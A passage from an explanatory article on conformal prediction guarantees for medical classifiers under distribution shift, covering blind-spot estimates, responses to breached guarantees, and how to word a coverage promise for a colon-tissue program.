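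With τ = 5, Pal and colleagues report a blind-spot mass of about 95% for movement data from wrist sensors, and the same for 275 hospital admissions sorted by main diagnosis. These figures depend heavily on how finely the developer divides the states. A sample of 275 admissions can contain five examples each of at most 55 diagnoses, so a detailed list of diagnoses makes a high figure almost inevitable. Pal and colleagues also divided the wrist data more finely for this comparison than in the rest of the paper. The agreement between the two figures is therefore weak evidence of a general pattern.

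The calculation also uses each state's share of the sample as its probability, which gives unseen states a probability of zero. With τ = 5, it counts the examples in states seen one to four times, whereas Good–Turing estimation would also count those in states seen five times. The reported figures are therefore more likely to be too low than too high for the states as defined.

A model can be accurate in states with little data because it can learn from similar states. If a system is right 90% of the time overall and 95% of cases fall in blind spots, its accuracy there must be at least 89%. The measure is most useful for deciding which states need more labels. It assumes that the sample comes from the deployment population, so it cannot detect a shift.

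### What to do when the guarantee fails

The quickest response to a breach is to have people review every case. In the tissue example, pathologists already read 400 of every 1,000 patches, so this would multiply their work by 2.5, and few laboratories have that much spare capacity. Pathologists also make mistakes, but their readings label every kind of patch, including those the program used to file without review, and the hospital needs such labels to recalibrate.

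Switching to a stricter rule keeps the program running. In *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025) run a betting test on each candidate threshold and mark those that exceed the risk limit as unreliable. The hospital could then switch to an unmarked threshold, though evidence against that one may not have accumulated yet. Another fallback is the strictest of several group thresholds, which Zhou and Wang tested on unfamiliar image generators. It removed every overrun they had observed, but at a 40% error budget it cut the acceptance rate from 70% to 3%. For an unknown configuration, Doula and Mühlhäuser fall back on the largest threshold, which produces larger prediction sets.

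Recalibrating on fresh data restores the guarantee for the new population, as long as that population stays the same. The hospital should use cases collected after the alarm, because the cases that triggered it are likely to contain an unusual number of misses. Each recalibration also carries a new risk that an unlucky sample will make it fall short of the guaranteed level. With δ = 0.10, the chance that this happens at least once in four independent recalibrations is 34%.

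Separate thresholds for rare classes require many more labels. In the 345-class simulation described earlier, Han, Qu and colleagues (2026, *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*) found that the chance that every class had a finite threshold reached 90% only when the expected number of labels for the rarest class was about 1.5 times the 91 required. If the rarest class makes up 0.1% of cases, that takes about 137,000 labels in total.

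*Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* makes better use of a smaller sample. It trains a second model on part of the new labels to predict where the old classifier fails, then uses the rest to calibrate within groups of high and low predicted reliability. This protects only the weak cases that the second model can recognise.

It is sensible for most hospitals to have people read the affected cases first, then use those readings to recalibrate, and return to automatic filing only after a new random audit. A hospital with too few people to read all the cases can use a stricter rule for automatic filing in the meantime.

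### Wording the promise

Zhou and Wang recommend that papers on systems with risk control report:

- the type of bound, δ and how the authors split the data;
- how often the system goes over budget across repeated splits, with confidence intervals;
- a comparison with random splits, which separates the effect of a shift from a programming error;
- the model's scores, so that others can repeat the audit.

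For language models, Doula and Mühlhäuser ask authors to state whether the deployment configuration is fixed, varies in a stable mixture or is unknown. Authors should report how coverage changes when calibration and deployment settings differ. If the configuration is unknown, they should also compare against a method designed for that case.

Both lists are for researchers. A hospital also needs to know which patients the figure covers, what counts as an error and when someone last checked. "90% guaranteed" answers none of this. With invented figures, the developer of the tissue program could write instead:

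> For colon-tissue patches from adults at Hospital A, the prediction set omits the correct tissue type in at most 10% of cases on average. This is not the chance of an error for a particular patient. The rate counts all omissions equally, whether or not the missing type is cancerous. We set the threshold in March 2026 from 1,000 randomly chosen patches, one per patient, using an exact binomial bound. There is up to a 10% chance (δ = 0.10) that this sample was unrepresentative and the true rate exceeds 10%. The figure applies only to model version 2.1 at 16-bit precision with scanner B. In September 2026 we audited 200 random live patches and found 17 omissions. Ten of the audited patches came from patients under 25, and four of those had omissions, so a pathologist now reads every patch from this group.

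The threshold behind this statement would be the 913th smallest score, from the earlier table. The date matters because the evidence gets weaker as patients and equipment change.

Few pathologists will read a paragraph like this beside every image, so the screen could show a shorter version, such as "Includes the correct type for about nine in ten patches at this hospital; less reliable for patients under 25", with a link to the full paragraph.

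### What regulators ask for

Machine learning software for medical use generally counts as a medical device, regulated by the Food and Drug Administration in the United States and under the Medical Device Regulation in the European Union. According to Kladny and colleagues, regulators in both places rely on standards and guidance that stress continuous monitoring, transparency and outputs that users can interpret. They add that FUTURE-AI, a consensus guideline for trustworthy AI in healthcare, explicitly includes calibrated uncertainty in its traceability requirements.

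In general terms, these expectations support live audits and clear statements. As Kladny and colleagues describe them, they do not specify a calibration size, a value of δ or a list of weak groups, so a developer might offer "90% coverage" with no further detail as the required measure of uncertainty. Kladny and colleagues call for communication standards and reporting practices that state what users can and cannot expect from a deployed conformal predictor.
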